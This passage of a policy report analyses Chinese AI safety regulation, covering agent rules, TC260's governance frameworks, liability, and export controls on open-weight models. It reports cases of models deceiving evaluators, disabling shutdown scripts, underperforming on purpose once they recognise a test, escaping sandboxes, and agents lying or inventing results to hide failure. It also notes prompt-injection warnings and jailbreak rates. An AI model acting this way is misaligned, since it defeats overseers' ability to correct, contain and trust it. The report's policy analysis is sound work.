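The companion rules are narrower and much stricter. They ban virtual partners for minors, though according to AI Safety in China they encourage companion services in principle if they meet defined requirements. The CAC moved quickly against a harm that parents could see and that involved family life and suicide. It has issued no comparably strict binding rule on loss of control, where the harm is still mostly hypothetical and the affected companies are among the country's most valued.

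### How agents became a subject for regulators

AI agents are programs that use a model and computer tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They became a policy problem in China early in 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread rapidly among ordinary users. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes the government's response. On 5 February, a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry warned of high security risks in some versions. In mid-March, the national computer emergency response team warned that attackers could hide instructions in web pages and make the agent leak data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named for OpenClaw's mascot, and the phrase drew over a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

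More formal documents followed. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw safely. It also published a 90-page report on autonomous agents that lists 11 security threats and matching countermeasures. According to AI Safety in China, the report focuses on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorized tool use, but it also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. In July TC260 released a practice guide on deploying and using agents, and on 18 September it opened a consultation on a second guide for agent developers.

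The policy of May 2026 has more authority, because the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued it together. The Standard reports that the policy names "operational loss of control" as a security risk and tells developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper agent behavior. It also says users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final say. These demands are sensible, but a demand to improve is hard to enforce without a test that a product can fail. Work has begun on a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which could provide such a test.

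In September 2025, TC260 also published guidelines that companies can use to classify AI security incidents, grade their severity and respond to them. Concordia AI notes that the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks.

### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. The framework divided AI risks into those that arise inside the technology, such as biased training data, and those that come from its use, such as deepfakes and access to weapons knowledge. It treated loss of control as a possible future risk and did not rule out an AI that would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power.

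Version 2.0, released a year later, described a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence as a possible start of such a scenario and added "preventing loss of control" to the framework's principles. It was also more practical. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures across research, deployment, operation and use, including a way for developers to return to an earlier version of a model. The advice on open-source models was less concrete. The drafters acknowledged that these models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but they responded with a call for stronger assessment, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found unsatisfying.

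TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi's visit to the White House. The national emergency response team organized the work on version 2.0. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support center among the drafters of version 3.0.

The biggest change is that the text now treats loss of control as a present risk as well as a future one. The preface describes a "self-accelerating" trend of models that optimize and recursively improve themselves, and it calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress could exceed human control. According to the list of model risks, models may "actively deceive evaluators, hide their true capabilities, or refuse user instructions" (in translation). The text supports this with cases from industry reports,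 without naming the models or their developers. One model disabled a script meant to shut it down, some deliberately performed worse after recognizing a test, and others exploited flaws in a test environment to "break through isolation" and intrude into real outside systems.

Version 3.0 also has separate sections on agents, robots and cyberattacks. The cyberattack section warns that an agent pursuing a legitimate task could decide to attack a computer system. An appendix sets out how to manage agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares the method to personnel management. An agent gets its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, a person approves its high-risk actions, and the operator cancels its credentials when retiring the agent. Another appendix sorts AI risks into five grades so that companies can match their precautions to the danger.

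The framework's most important request to developers of frontier models is that they check safety during training as well as before launch. Zhao stresses that it gives no outside evaluator an enforceable right to see the training. The framework also asks companies to build safety requirements into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told state television that testing should combine a company's own assessment, third-party verification, and spot checks by regulators. Making that system compulsory and including dangerous capabilities in the tests would close much of the gap in China's filing process.

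In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, called the framework "not mandatory" but a benchmark that regulators may follow. Guidance has become more authoritative in this way before. The chatbot checklist began as a TC260 technical document, became a national standard within two years, and guides officials who can keep a product off the market.

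The parts of the framework that cover frontier risks are further from becoming requirements. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, who urged it to anticipate frontier risks and explore mutual international recognition of test results. But Concordia AI lists TC260's priorities for 2026 as agents, AI companions, safeguards, data protection, the grading of applications, and companies' security capabilities. Deception and loss of control would have to fit under one of those headings. The CAC-linked report of September 2026 that Samm Sacks has described recommends testing before release but does not require it.

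Parts of the framework would make it an awkward basis for a shared agenda with the United States. The framework calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority". It lists the export controls of "individual countries" as a security risk to AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. According to OhmyNews, the appendix on trustworthy AI also includes a right not to be forced to take sides. American negotiators could use the sections on agents and cyberattacks, but they could hardly endorse the whole list, since it treats their own chip policy as a risk.

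### What companies test and publish

Guidance can still work if companies follow it, but their record is mixed. Concordia AI found that five of ten leading developers had published safety results with at least one release. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other five run serious tests and keep the results private, or hardly test at all.

Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or pushed against their limits, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026). In one experiment, agents built on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their abilities to win a simulated business tender, and lied again when told to retry. In another, agents that had failed at a task invented results and files to hide the failure. Most of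 these cases come from controlled experiments, many designed to expose failures, and Reuters found no evidence of a Chinese agent escaping to the wider internet by itself. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot say they regularly test their systems and update their safeguards. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment warned that incidents in China might not become public.

In August, testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute revealed that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model during tests, The Standard reports. The finding showed the value of outside testing, but the Chinese filing process does not require a similar test.

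Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor is the best continuous record from within China's safety community. It tracks models from 15 leading developers around the world, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* explains that the monitor covers cyber offense, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and that, unlike developers' own reports, it applies the same approach to every company over time.

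In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The group launched a second version of the platform in July. Its August update, listed in the archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The new version could itself have changed the scores, so the size of the increase is less certain than the earlier finding of stagnation. That stagnation also fits the incentives in Chinese law. A developer must train its chatbot to refuse forbidden requests to get it cleared, but making the chatbot easier to shut down does not help its filing.

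The government-backed tester CAICT has started to widen its work. Its early results for 2025 covered hallucination, and all 15 models tested had rates above 10%, according to ChinAI. In July 2025, it published safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies. ChinAI found that CAICT's tests had identified high risks in Chinese models, but that most of the reported results were anonymous. Anonymity probably helps persuade companies to take part, since CAICT recruits them through an industry alliance, but it also prevents customers and foreign governments from connecting a bad result to a product.

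On 10 February 2026 CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. It adds tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as tests for agents and for industries such as energy and finance. The first results covered agents that run on users' devices. These agents rarely generated harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Concordia AI noted that the tests planned for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and that it was unclear when CAICT would publish results on the frontier risks.

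Thirteen companies also signed voluntary commitments on agent safety in early February under the same industry alliance. More recently, Concordia AI has recorded a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and limits on what Moonshot's Kimi will do in offensive hacking. DeepSeek received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), as did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. Mistral came last, even though the European Union has some of the world's strictest AI law.

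## Judging which new Chinese measures are plausible

Most provisions on dangerous AI in Chinese frameworks are still advisory, but the government plans to make some of them binding. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, said that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of a model, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). He did not say which duties would come first, but five questions help to predict this.

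### The five-question test

1. Does an agency own it? Some body must have the power to punish a company that disobeys, and a reason to use it.
2. Does it extend an existing tool? A regulator can add a line to a checklist within months. A new kind of license needs staff, a legal basis and usually a bargain between ministries.
3. What does it cost growth and self-reliance? A burden on one niche product is much easier to accept than a burden on every leading developer.
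4. Does it serve political security? A measure that calms the public or shows officials more of what companies do can win support that safety alone would not.
5. Can Beijing adopt it without seeming to yield to Washington? An idea from a Chinese committee can succeed where the same idea from an American executive would fail.

The 2026 rule on AI companions does well on all five criteria. The CAC already policed what chatbots write, so the rule had an agency to enforce it and a means of doing so. It burdened only a small industry, it responded to parents' fears about suicide and dependence, and Washington had not asked for it.

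Cost matters most of these questions because it decides whether a measure arrives at all, unless the Party sees a threat to stability. Ownership and existing tools mostly affect how soon it can arrive. The test is based on how Beijing has behaved in fairly calm times, so it probably underestimates what the government would do after a serious accident.

### How a draft becomes a rule

In the standard sequence, scholars propose a rule, a standards committee such as TC260 turns parts of it into guidance, a ministry issues an interim measure, and the legislature later writes the parts that worked into law. Legal scholars interviewed for China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), including Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) and Dai Xin of Peking University, want to keep roughly this order. According to Mondaq's summary of their views, *Artificial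 Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*, rules for particular sectors would come first, and the rules on algorithm registration and security assessment would move to a higher level of law within three to five years.

The steps often come in a different order. For chatbots, the CAC issued its interim measure in 2023, and TC260 wrote the detailed checklist afterwards.

The companion rule shows how quickly a draft can take effect. The CAC published the draft for comment in December 2025 and issued the final version on 10 April 2026. The rule took effect on 15 July, less than seven months after the draft. According to AI Safety in China, the draft covered all "human-like" AI and required a person to take over a conversation in an emergency, such as when a user talked of suicide. The final rule covers only services that offer continuous emotional interaction, and it lets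 the company take "necessary intervention measures" and call a guardian or emergency contact instead. The protections for children, however, became stricter. Other drafts will probably change similarly, losing the duties that are expensive to run at scale and keeping those that the public wants.

Passing a full law takes longer. Zhang Xinbao, a professor at Renmin University, led an expert draft of a personal information law in 2019 and took part in the whole legislative process. The law that the legislature adopted in 2021 resembles his draft in some respects, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026).

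Provinces and cities also try out rules before the national government does. Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in a state news magazine, reports that Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen have given AI regulations a first reading, and that Guangzhou is close to a third reading. These regulations are mainly meant to promote the industry. But Jiangsu's draft would make providers explain algorithmic decisions in fields such as medicine and finance, and Hangzhou's would forbid companies from using AI as a pretext for abusive layoffs. Experts told the magazine that only national law can settle who is liable for AI, what rights citizens have, and how to govern AI across regions.

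### Dangerous-capability tests in the filing system

In the present filing process, testers ask a chatbot questions and grade its answers. For a cyber test, they would instead give the model tools and a practice network and record how far it broke in. For biology, specialists would judge whether the model gave more help with a pathogen than a textbook does. For loss of control, testers would look for signs that a model hides its abilities or works around a shutdown command. The CAC would also need a much stricter pass mark than the 90% it accepts on general questions, and a policy for models that fail.

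The CAC would be the obvious agency to oversee the tests, and it has shown interest. The Indian Express reports that on 1 September the CAC called for vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes. Framework 3.0 and the CAC-linked report that recommends testing before release followed later that month. Because these are Chinese documents, Beijing could adopt the tests without appearing to copy Washington.

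Cyber tests are the most developed. When CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, according to AI Safety in China. The models refused fewer than 40% of advanced attempts to get around their safeguards. In its November 2025 safety report, CAICT did not discuss biological or nuclear risks, and it gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger very severe but unlikely in the near term. CAICT has since added tests for deception and loss of control to its benchmark, so its view may have changed.

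The main objection is that testing would delay releases. Developers release new versions often, and they would lose customers if a test took weeks. Few Chinese institutions can run the harder tests, and the most capable of them, Shanghai AI Laboratory, trains competing models. The security ministries might also dislike a growing collection of reports on how Chinese models can attack Chinese networks.

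The CAC could limit the delay by testing only new flagship models and starting with cyberattacks. The clearest sign that it planned such testing would be a draft revision of the national filing standard that included a cyber test and a pass mark. Another TC260 paper on testing methods would be much weaker evidence.

### Compulsory reports of serious incidents

Wang also said on 3 November that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, a Vietnamese report. To make this a legal duty, a regulator would have to define a serious incident, name the agency that receives the reports, and set a deadline and a penalty. It would also have to decide whether companies must report near misses, such as a model breaking out of its test environment without harming anyone. Engineers elsewhere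 could learn a lot from such a case, but the company has a strong incentive not to disclose it.

This measure has powerful backers and would cost little. In July, Xi called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, an American research institute. TC260 has already written guidelines for grading incidents. Officials concerned with political security would also want to hear about a failure before the public does. Sina Finance reports that Wang called for countries to coordinate their vulnerability notices, risk warnings and responses under a multilateral framework, and Beijing could present the rule abroad as its own contribution to that effort.

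Getting honest reports is harder. The CAC, the industry ministry and both security ministries could each claim the right to receive them, so a company might have to report one failure four times. Managers who expect punishment will be tempted to classify an incident as minor. The model law drafted by CASS scholars would help. According to ChinaFile, it would require companies to set up whistleblower systems and to pay at least twelve months' wages to any employee they retaliated against for reporting a safety concern.

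Wang's call to "disclose" could mean publishing incident reports, but a rule that sends them only to the government seems much more likely. Such a rule would still be useful, because Beijing can warn other countries only about incidents it knows of. A draft from the CAC or the industry ministry with a reporting deadline measured in hours would show that a binding rule was close.

### Binding standards for agents

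Chinese agencies have already started work on rules for AI agents. The CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry have a joint policy on agents from May 2026, and work on a mandatory standard has begun. According to AI Safety in China, TC260's report on autonomous agents proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years. They include standards for testing agents, for connections between agents, and for groups of agents working together. A general security framework for agents is likely to come first.

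A useful standard would make Framework 3.0's advice on identities and permissions mandatory. It would also require a record of each agent's actions and a way for a person to stop the agent. Legal scholars have proposed similar requirements in the CASS draft, which would make providers let users withdraw an agent's authorization and end its operation. In March, scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) put the limits of agents' behavior first on their list of AI law research topics.

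The AI Plus campaign is the main reason to expect a mild text. Beijing wants factories and offices to use agents widely, and an agent that asks for permission at every step saves little work. Companies will probably argue that agents should need approval only before payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse. The technology also changes faster than a committee can write standards for it.

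The code on the final document will show whether the standard is mandatory ("GB") or voluntary ("GB/T"). A voluntary standard would still matter if a CAC regulation required companies to follow it. Either kind would have little effect on an agent that a developer uses only internally, unless it explicitly covered internal use.

### Liability for harm

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its *Opinions on Adjudicating AI-Related Disputes in Accordance with Law*, which gives lower courts guidance in 24 articles. Sacks calls it a ruling that can make producers and sellers of AI systems liable for harm to people or property, but it does not decide any case, and its product liability rule is narrower than that description suggests.

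Under Article 3, a person harmed by AI must prove that the developer, provider or user was at fault, unless a statute says otherwise. Judges consider how autonomous the system was, what the company did to prevent harm, and how far the user could foresee and control it. Article 9 applies product liability only to AI in physical form. A hospital patient injured by a defective delivery robot can therefore sue the manufacturer without proving fault, but a hospital normally has to prove fault if a software agent deletes its records.

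*China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (Chang Tsi & Partners, 2026) describes two earlier cases that show how courts judge fault. One court cleared a provider that had given clear warnings about its model's limitations. Another held a search platform liable for defamation because it had published false generated text next to the claimant's photograph.

Several scholars want to go further and reverse the burden of proof, so that a provider would have to show it was not at fault. The CASS draft does this and also makes developers liable for specific failures, such as inadequate safety testing. Under the CUPL draft, providers of foundation models (general models on which others build products) share liability if they knew or should have known of misuse. The Nanjing University draft divides liability by fault, control and contribution to the harm. Li Shiliang, a lawyer and member of the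 national legislature, said in Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) that China needs to be more vigorous in holding developers legally responsible.

The court cannot easily reverse the burden of proof on its own, because Article 3 requires exceptions to be made by statute. It also told judges to tolerate failed innovation, and Article 13 gives open-source developers some protection. But Article 17 already gives claimants limited help. If a company controls electronic evidence and withholds it without good reason, a court may accept the other side's account of its contents. This gives developers a reason to keep good records, which investigators could also use after an accident.

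A presumption of fault in an official bill would signal a real change. Even then, lawsuits would do little about the worst dangers, because no company could pay for a catastrophe and victims would often struggle to prove which model had caused it.

### A comprehensive AI law

The government has announced plans for an AI law more than once. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 it replaced that entry with a vaguer promise to advance legislation for AI's sound development (Geopolitechs, 2025). The National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published a draft, according to The Legal 500. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up research on AI legislation, and Wang's statement in November was the latest push.

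Legal scholars have not waited. At least four groups have written full drafts, none of which has official status.

| Draft | Published | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| CASS, "Model Law" | August 2023, later updated | A dedicated AI regulator; licenses for high-risk AI; reversed burden of proof for providers |
| CUPL | March 2024 | Rules based on risk; human supervision and audits; shared liability for foundation models |
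| Nanjing University | April 2026 | A 13-page "basic law" with prohibited and high-risk uses; details left to regulations |
| Zhejiang University | October 2026 | User rights; fewer duplicate checks and less paperwork for companies |

The two 2026 drafts are closer to the government's current thinking. According to AI Safety in China, the Nanjing draft is less than half as long as the CASS and CUPL texts and would let ministries write the detailed rules. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reports that the Zhejiang draft responds to companies' complaints about repeated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. Neither approach would seriously threaten the agencies that now share control of AI, whereas the dedicated regulator CASS proposes would take power from several of them.

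Many experts doubt that China needs a single comprehensive AI law yet. Two articles in state media argued in April that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. Zhang Linghan, lead author of the CUPL draft, argues that AI legislation is evolving and has not stalled. According to AI Safety in China, she would add AI clauses to other laws, such as the road traffic law, as the legislature revises them.

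An official draft by the end of 2027 is quite possible, but adoption by then is unlikely. The personal information law took about two years from expert draft to adoption, and AI affects more ministries. The NDRC's prominent role suggests that the text would promote industry at least as much as restrain it. An NPC plan that scheduled a named AI bill for its first reading would be better evidence that a law is coming than another official's promise to move quickly.

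The law's value for safety would depend on a few clauses. The most interesting proposal comes from Zhou Hui, who led the CASS draft. AI Safety in China reports that he wants the State Council to be able to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. This power is more plausible than any permanent limit on training because it would not burden companies until the government used it, and the Party is comfortable with emergency powers.

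### Evaluators inside companies during training

An evaluator who works inside a laboratory can notice a dangerous ability months before launch and can examine models the company never releases. Amodei's version would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, with checkpoints when a model reached specified capabilities. China would need skilled evaluators, a legal right for them to enter laboratories, and someone with the power to stop a training run on their advice.

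The closest existing tool is ethics review, though it does not include monitoring a model during training. On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies finalized measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which review projects before they begin. Some high-risk projects need a second review by experts, and an institution can hire an outside center to do the work. The earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text removed that phrase. Under that draft, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, the committees check for danger to human life and for threats to the Party-led social order.

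Some Chinese scholars have suggested stronger supervision. According to DigiChina, the 2023 CASS draft called for an independent body to report each year on developers of foundation models. Security officials might also like to monitor the country's most important laboratories permanently.

Companies would fear for their trade secrets, especially if the evaluators came from a competing institute. The political obstacle is probably greater, because Amodei's essay combines embedded evaluators with measures to block chip sales to China and preserve the American lead. Beijing would find it hard to adopt the idea under that name. A Chinese version would more likely grow out of ethics review. The standards that CAICT and another institute are preparing for the ethics review committees will show whether this is happening. If they list frontier training as a high-risk activity and require tests at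 set points during the run, China will have taken a real step toward outside evaluation.

### A license or cap for the largest training runs

A license would let a company start a very large training run once it met certain conditions, while a cap would forbid runs above a given size whatever precautions the company took. Both require a threshold, a reliable record of who uses how much compute, and an agency with the power to block a run. The NDRC knows the most about data centers, but its job is to get more of them built.

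The commerce ministry has already proposed a size threshold in its draft export controls. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict transfers abroad of core technology for certain models trained on "important data". The controls would apply if a model had at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance. The draft shows that Chinese officials can write a threshold, but it would control where a model goes after training and would not stop anyone from training it.

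Parameter count is also a poor measure of the size of a training run. The compute required depends on the amount of training data as well, and many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. A training license would work better with a threshold in FLOP.

A limit of either kind would restrict the companies that Beijing hopes will catch up with America. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A cap would hold back such plans while American companies kept their lead, and Beijing has rejected the premise of an American-led slowdown. The closest Chinese precedent for a license is the CASS proposal to license high-risk AI, which has remained an academic draft for more than three years.

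The government could more easily require companies to register large training runs than to get permission for them. Officials would learn what was being built, and the burden on developers would be small. A registration rule would also be the most useful early sign that licensing was coming, because a regulator cannot license runs it does not know about.

### What an accident could change

Chinese rules often follow incidents, as Sacks points out, because the Party needs to show that it responds to public demands. A visible accident could shorten the usual process from years to weeks. If an agent shut down a hospital network, for example, the CAC could immediately order companies to suspend similar products, then write the formal rule. Compulsory cyber tests, which now face objections that they cause delays, would become much easier to defend.

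But the same accident could also make Beijing more secretive, even if it led to stricter rules at home. On the Trivium China Podcast, Kendra Schaefer argues that a major security incident is the one thing that could change Beijing's calculations about open-weight releases. She also expects the government to respond as it did to COVID-19, by withholding information about what happened.

Where the accident happened would matter a great deal. If an American model failed, Chinese officials could learn from it without blaming a Chinese company or themselves. Wang has already cited several AI safety incidents around the world this year as a reason for cooperation, and said a Chinese model had helped respond to one of them. A failure inside a leading Chinese laboratory would be the hardest to learn about, since it could embarrass the company, the local government and the national regulator. A reporting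 duty would therefore do more good if it existed before the accident, when officials had less to hide.

### Which measures are likely, and which would help most

The table gives the author's own judgment. The percentages are rough estimates of the chance that Beijing will formally adopt each measure by the end of 2027 without a major accident first. A published draft does not count as adoption. The safety ranking runs from 1, the most valuable, and assumes that officials enforce each measure competently.

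Embedded outside evaluators and a limit on training runs would help most, but they are also the least likely measures, partly because they would interfere most with leading developers. Dangerous-capability tests offer the best combination of usefulness and likelihood. A limit on training runs would help less than embedded evaluators because a limit in China alone would not restrict the strongest American models. The usefulness of a license depends on the quality of the evidence behind it.

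| Measure | Chance by end of 2027 | Safety rank | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standards for agents | 75% | 5 | Several agencies already support them; they may be mild and miss internal use |
| Compulsory incident reports to the government | 65% | 4 | Cheap and useful to officials; companies may hide near misses |
| Dangerous-capability tests in the filing system, at least for cyberattacks | 45% | 3 | The CAC has the tool and the interest; the tests would come after training |
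| A comprehensive AI law | 15% | 6 | No official draft yet; its value depends on clauses such as a power to suspend development |
| Reversed burden of proof for AI providers | 10% | 7 | It needs a statute; lawsuits come too late for the worst harms |
| Outside evaluators inside companies during training | 5% | 1 | They could find dangers earliest; no agency owns the idea, and it looks American |
| A license or cap for the largest training runs | 3% | 2 | It could stop a dangerous run before it starts; it conflicts directly with China's effort to catch up |

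## How China may control open-weight models

Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights the way Beijing can repeal a rule that turns out badly. People abroad copy the file within hours, and neither the developer nor the CAC can see what they do with it. But publication is also how Chinese developers won most of their foreign users, so deciding how to control it is the hardest domestic choice in Chinese AI policy. Officials worked on it during the second half of 2026 without fully settling it.

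### What China gains from publishing weights

Developers often download an existing model, train it further on their own data and publish the result, called a derivative. Roughly 70% of the derivatives on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, now use Chinese base models, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Just Security reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads there over the past year, and that Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 200,000 derivatives. These figures measure popularity among developers. A student's experiment counts as much as a bank's customer service system, and many downloads never lead to a product.

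Some of the derivatives are important, though. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which had government funding and was Japan's largest model when it came out in March, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model uses Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted in Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), expects countries that adopt such models to "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them.

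Open release also suits companies that are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's compute. Such a company cannot serve the whole world from its own servers, but foreign hosts can run its published model on theirs. Publication also helps with trust. A product director at Z.ai, the Beijing company also known as Zhipu, said that Americans would not accept paid access to a Chinese company's servers, so Z.ai had to release its models openly to enter the American market. The attention from a strong release also helps startups attract investors and talented engineers.

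Cheung and Wang add that Chinese ministries, banks and the army can run an open model offline on classified data. A ban on foreign release would not remove that benefit, because a developer could still give these institutions the weights privately.

### From private consultations to a published draft

In June the commerce ministry began closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). Reuters revealed the talks on 7 July. According to a summary of the report by RANE, a risk intelligence company, the restrictions might cover both open and closed models, and officials might make leaking or stealing Chinese model technology an offense under the National Security Law. Later that month, according to OODA Loop, people involved described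 a more drastic option, under which foreigners could no longer download certain weights but could still use the models as an online service.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that China's leadership wants both openness and control, and had not yet decided how to balance them. Xi seemed to favour openness in his speech of 17 July, when he called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Two days later, Alibaba announced that Qwen 3.8 would be open, after keeping the previous version closed. But the newsletter AI Under Heaven points out that Xi's slogan dates from a 2017 policy document and refers broadly to sharing technology. Xi's next point was that AI must be secure and controllable.

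Chinese scholars had already suggested a way to do so, called "tiered governance". At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to file basic open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Technology that bears on national security would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a "negative list" that would bar the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining the tiered approach to the public. This suggests that officials are sympathetic to the approach, but not that they have decided to adopt it.

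On 16 October, a State Council meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang called for AI measures to be "graded and classified" by industry and for stronger risk assessment, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会* (2026). The same day, the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, the first official text on the subject.

### What the October draft covers and what it leaves free

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export (prohibited) or may export only with a license (restricted). The announcement proposes 40 additions, 23 of them in AI. Of the AI entries, six would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The table combines the English list in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) with the commerce ministry's published answers to questions.

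| Treatment | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Export prohibited | AI that writes and disguises malicious code above set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems; models trained on "core data", the most sensitive legal category; high-performance agents for highly sensitive systems; some detectors of faked content |
| License required | Weights, source code and architecture of models above any one of three thresholds; most models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category; strong tools for finding software vulnerabilities; advanced agents; some chip designs and technology for large computing clusters |
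| Automatic license | Restricted AI technology that a company open-sources, uses in its own computing centers abroad, or needs for joint research using foreign resources |
| No control | Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers; use of a restricted model through an online service, an app or a lightweight version on a device |

The three thresholds are 10^26 FLOP of training compute, 2 trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten. The rule on important data is a separate entry, although early coverage in The Straits Times merged the two. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP as of 20 October, and that the largest training runs used about a fifth of that. It found four models with more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen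 3.8 Max. The draft does not name a ranking for the top-ten test, which could rest on performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

The comment period ended on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the additions as a proposal. One part has been in force since 16 October and requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before they transfer any listed technology abroad, including by licensing a model's weights to a foreign user.

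The effect on open-weight models depends mostly on how readily the ministry grants the "automatic license." The ministry says companies can export essentially as soon as they report. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, notes that China has used automatic licenses for imported goods since 2004, usually with a ten-working-day wait, but has no established procedure for technology. So far the ministry has moved quickly. Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the steps for open-sourcing, according to the CCTV-linked account quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Colville still thinks the ministries have gained leverage, since they could later use the same procedure to delay or block a release.

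The prohibited entry on malicious code could matter more than the size thresholds. The automatic license covers only restricted technology, so a model that fell under the prohibition could not legally be released openly. It is unclear whether strong hacking ability alone could put a general-purpose model under the prohibition. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that officials may ask whether a system is designed specifically or mainly for sensitive targets, and a general chatbot would probably not count as one. Models already in the public domain are exempt either way. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

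The draft has a weakness as a safety measure. According to ChinaTalk, the registration form asks for the recipient, the end user and the end use. A company that posts weights on a public website cannot know any of these, and officials would learn little from the answers about what the model can do.

### Kimi K3 and the US-UK test

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then jointly tested its hacking ability. In one test, ExploitBench, the model received known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and had to turn them into working attacks. The benchmark grades 16 stages, ending with making the target run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of 24% for Z.ai's older GLM-5.2, but did not reach the last stage in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest comparison models reached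 it in an average of 20 tasks, according to TechInformed.

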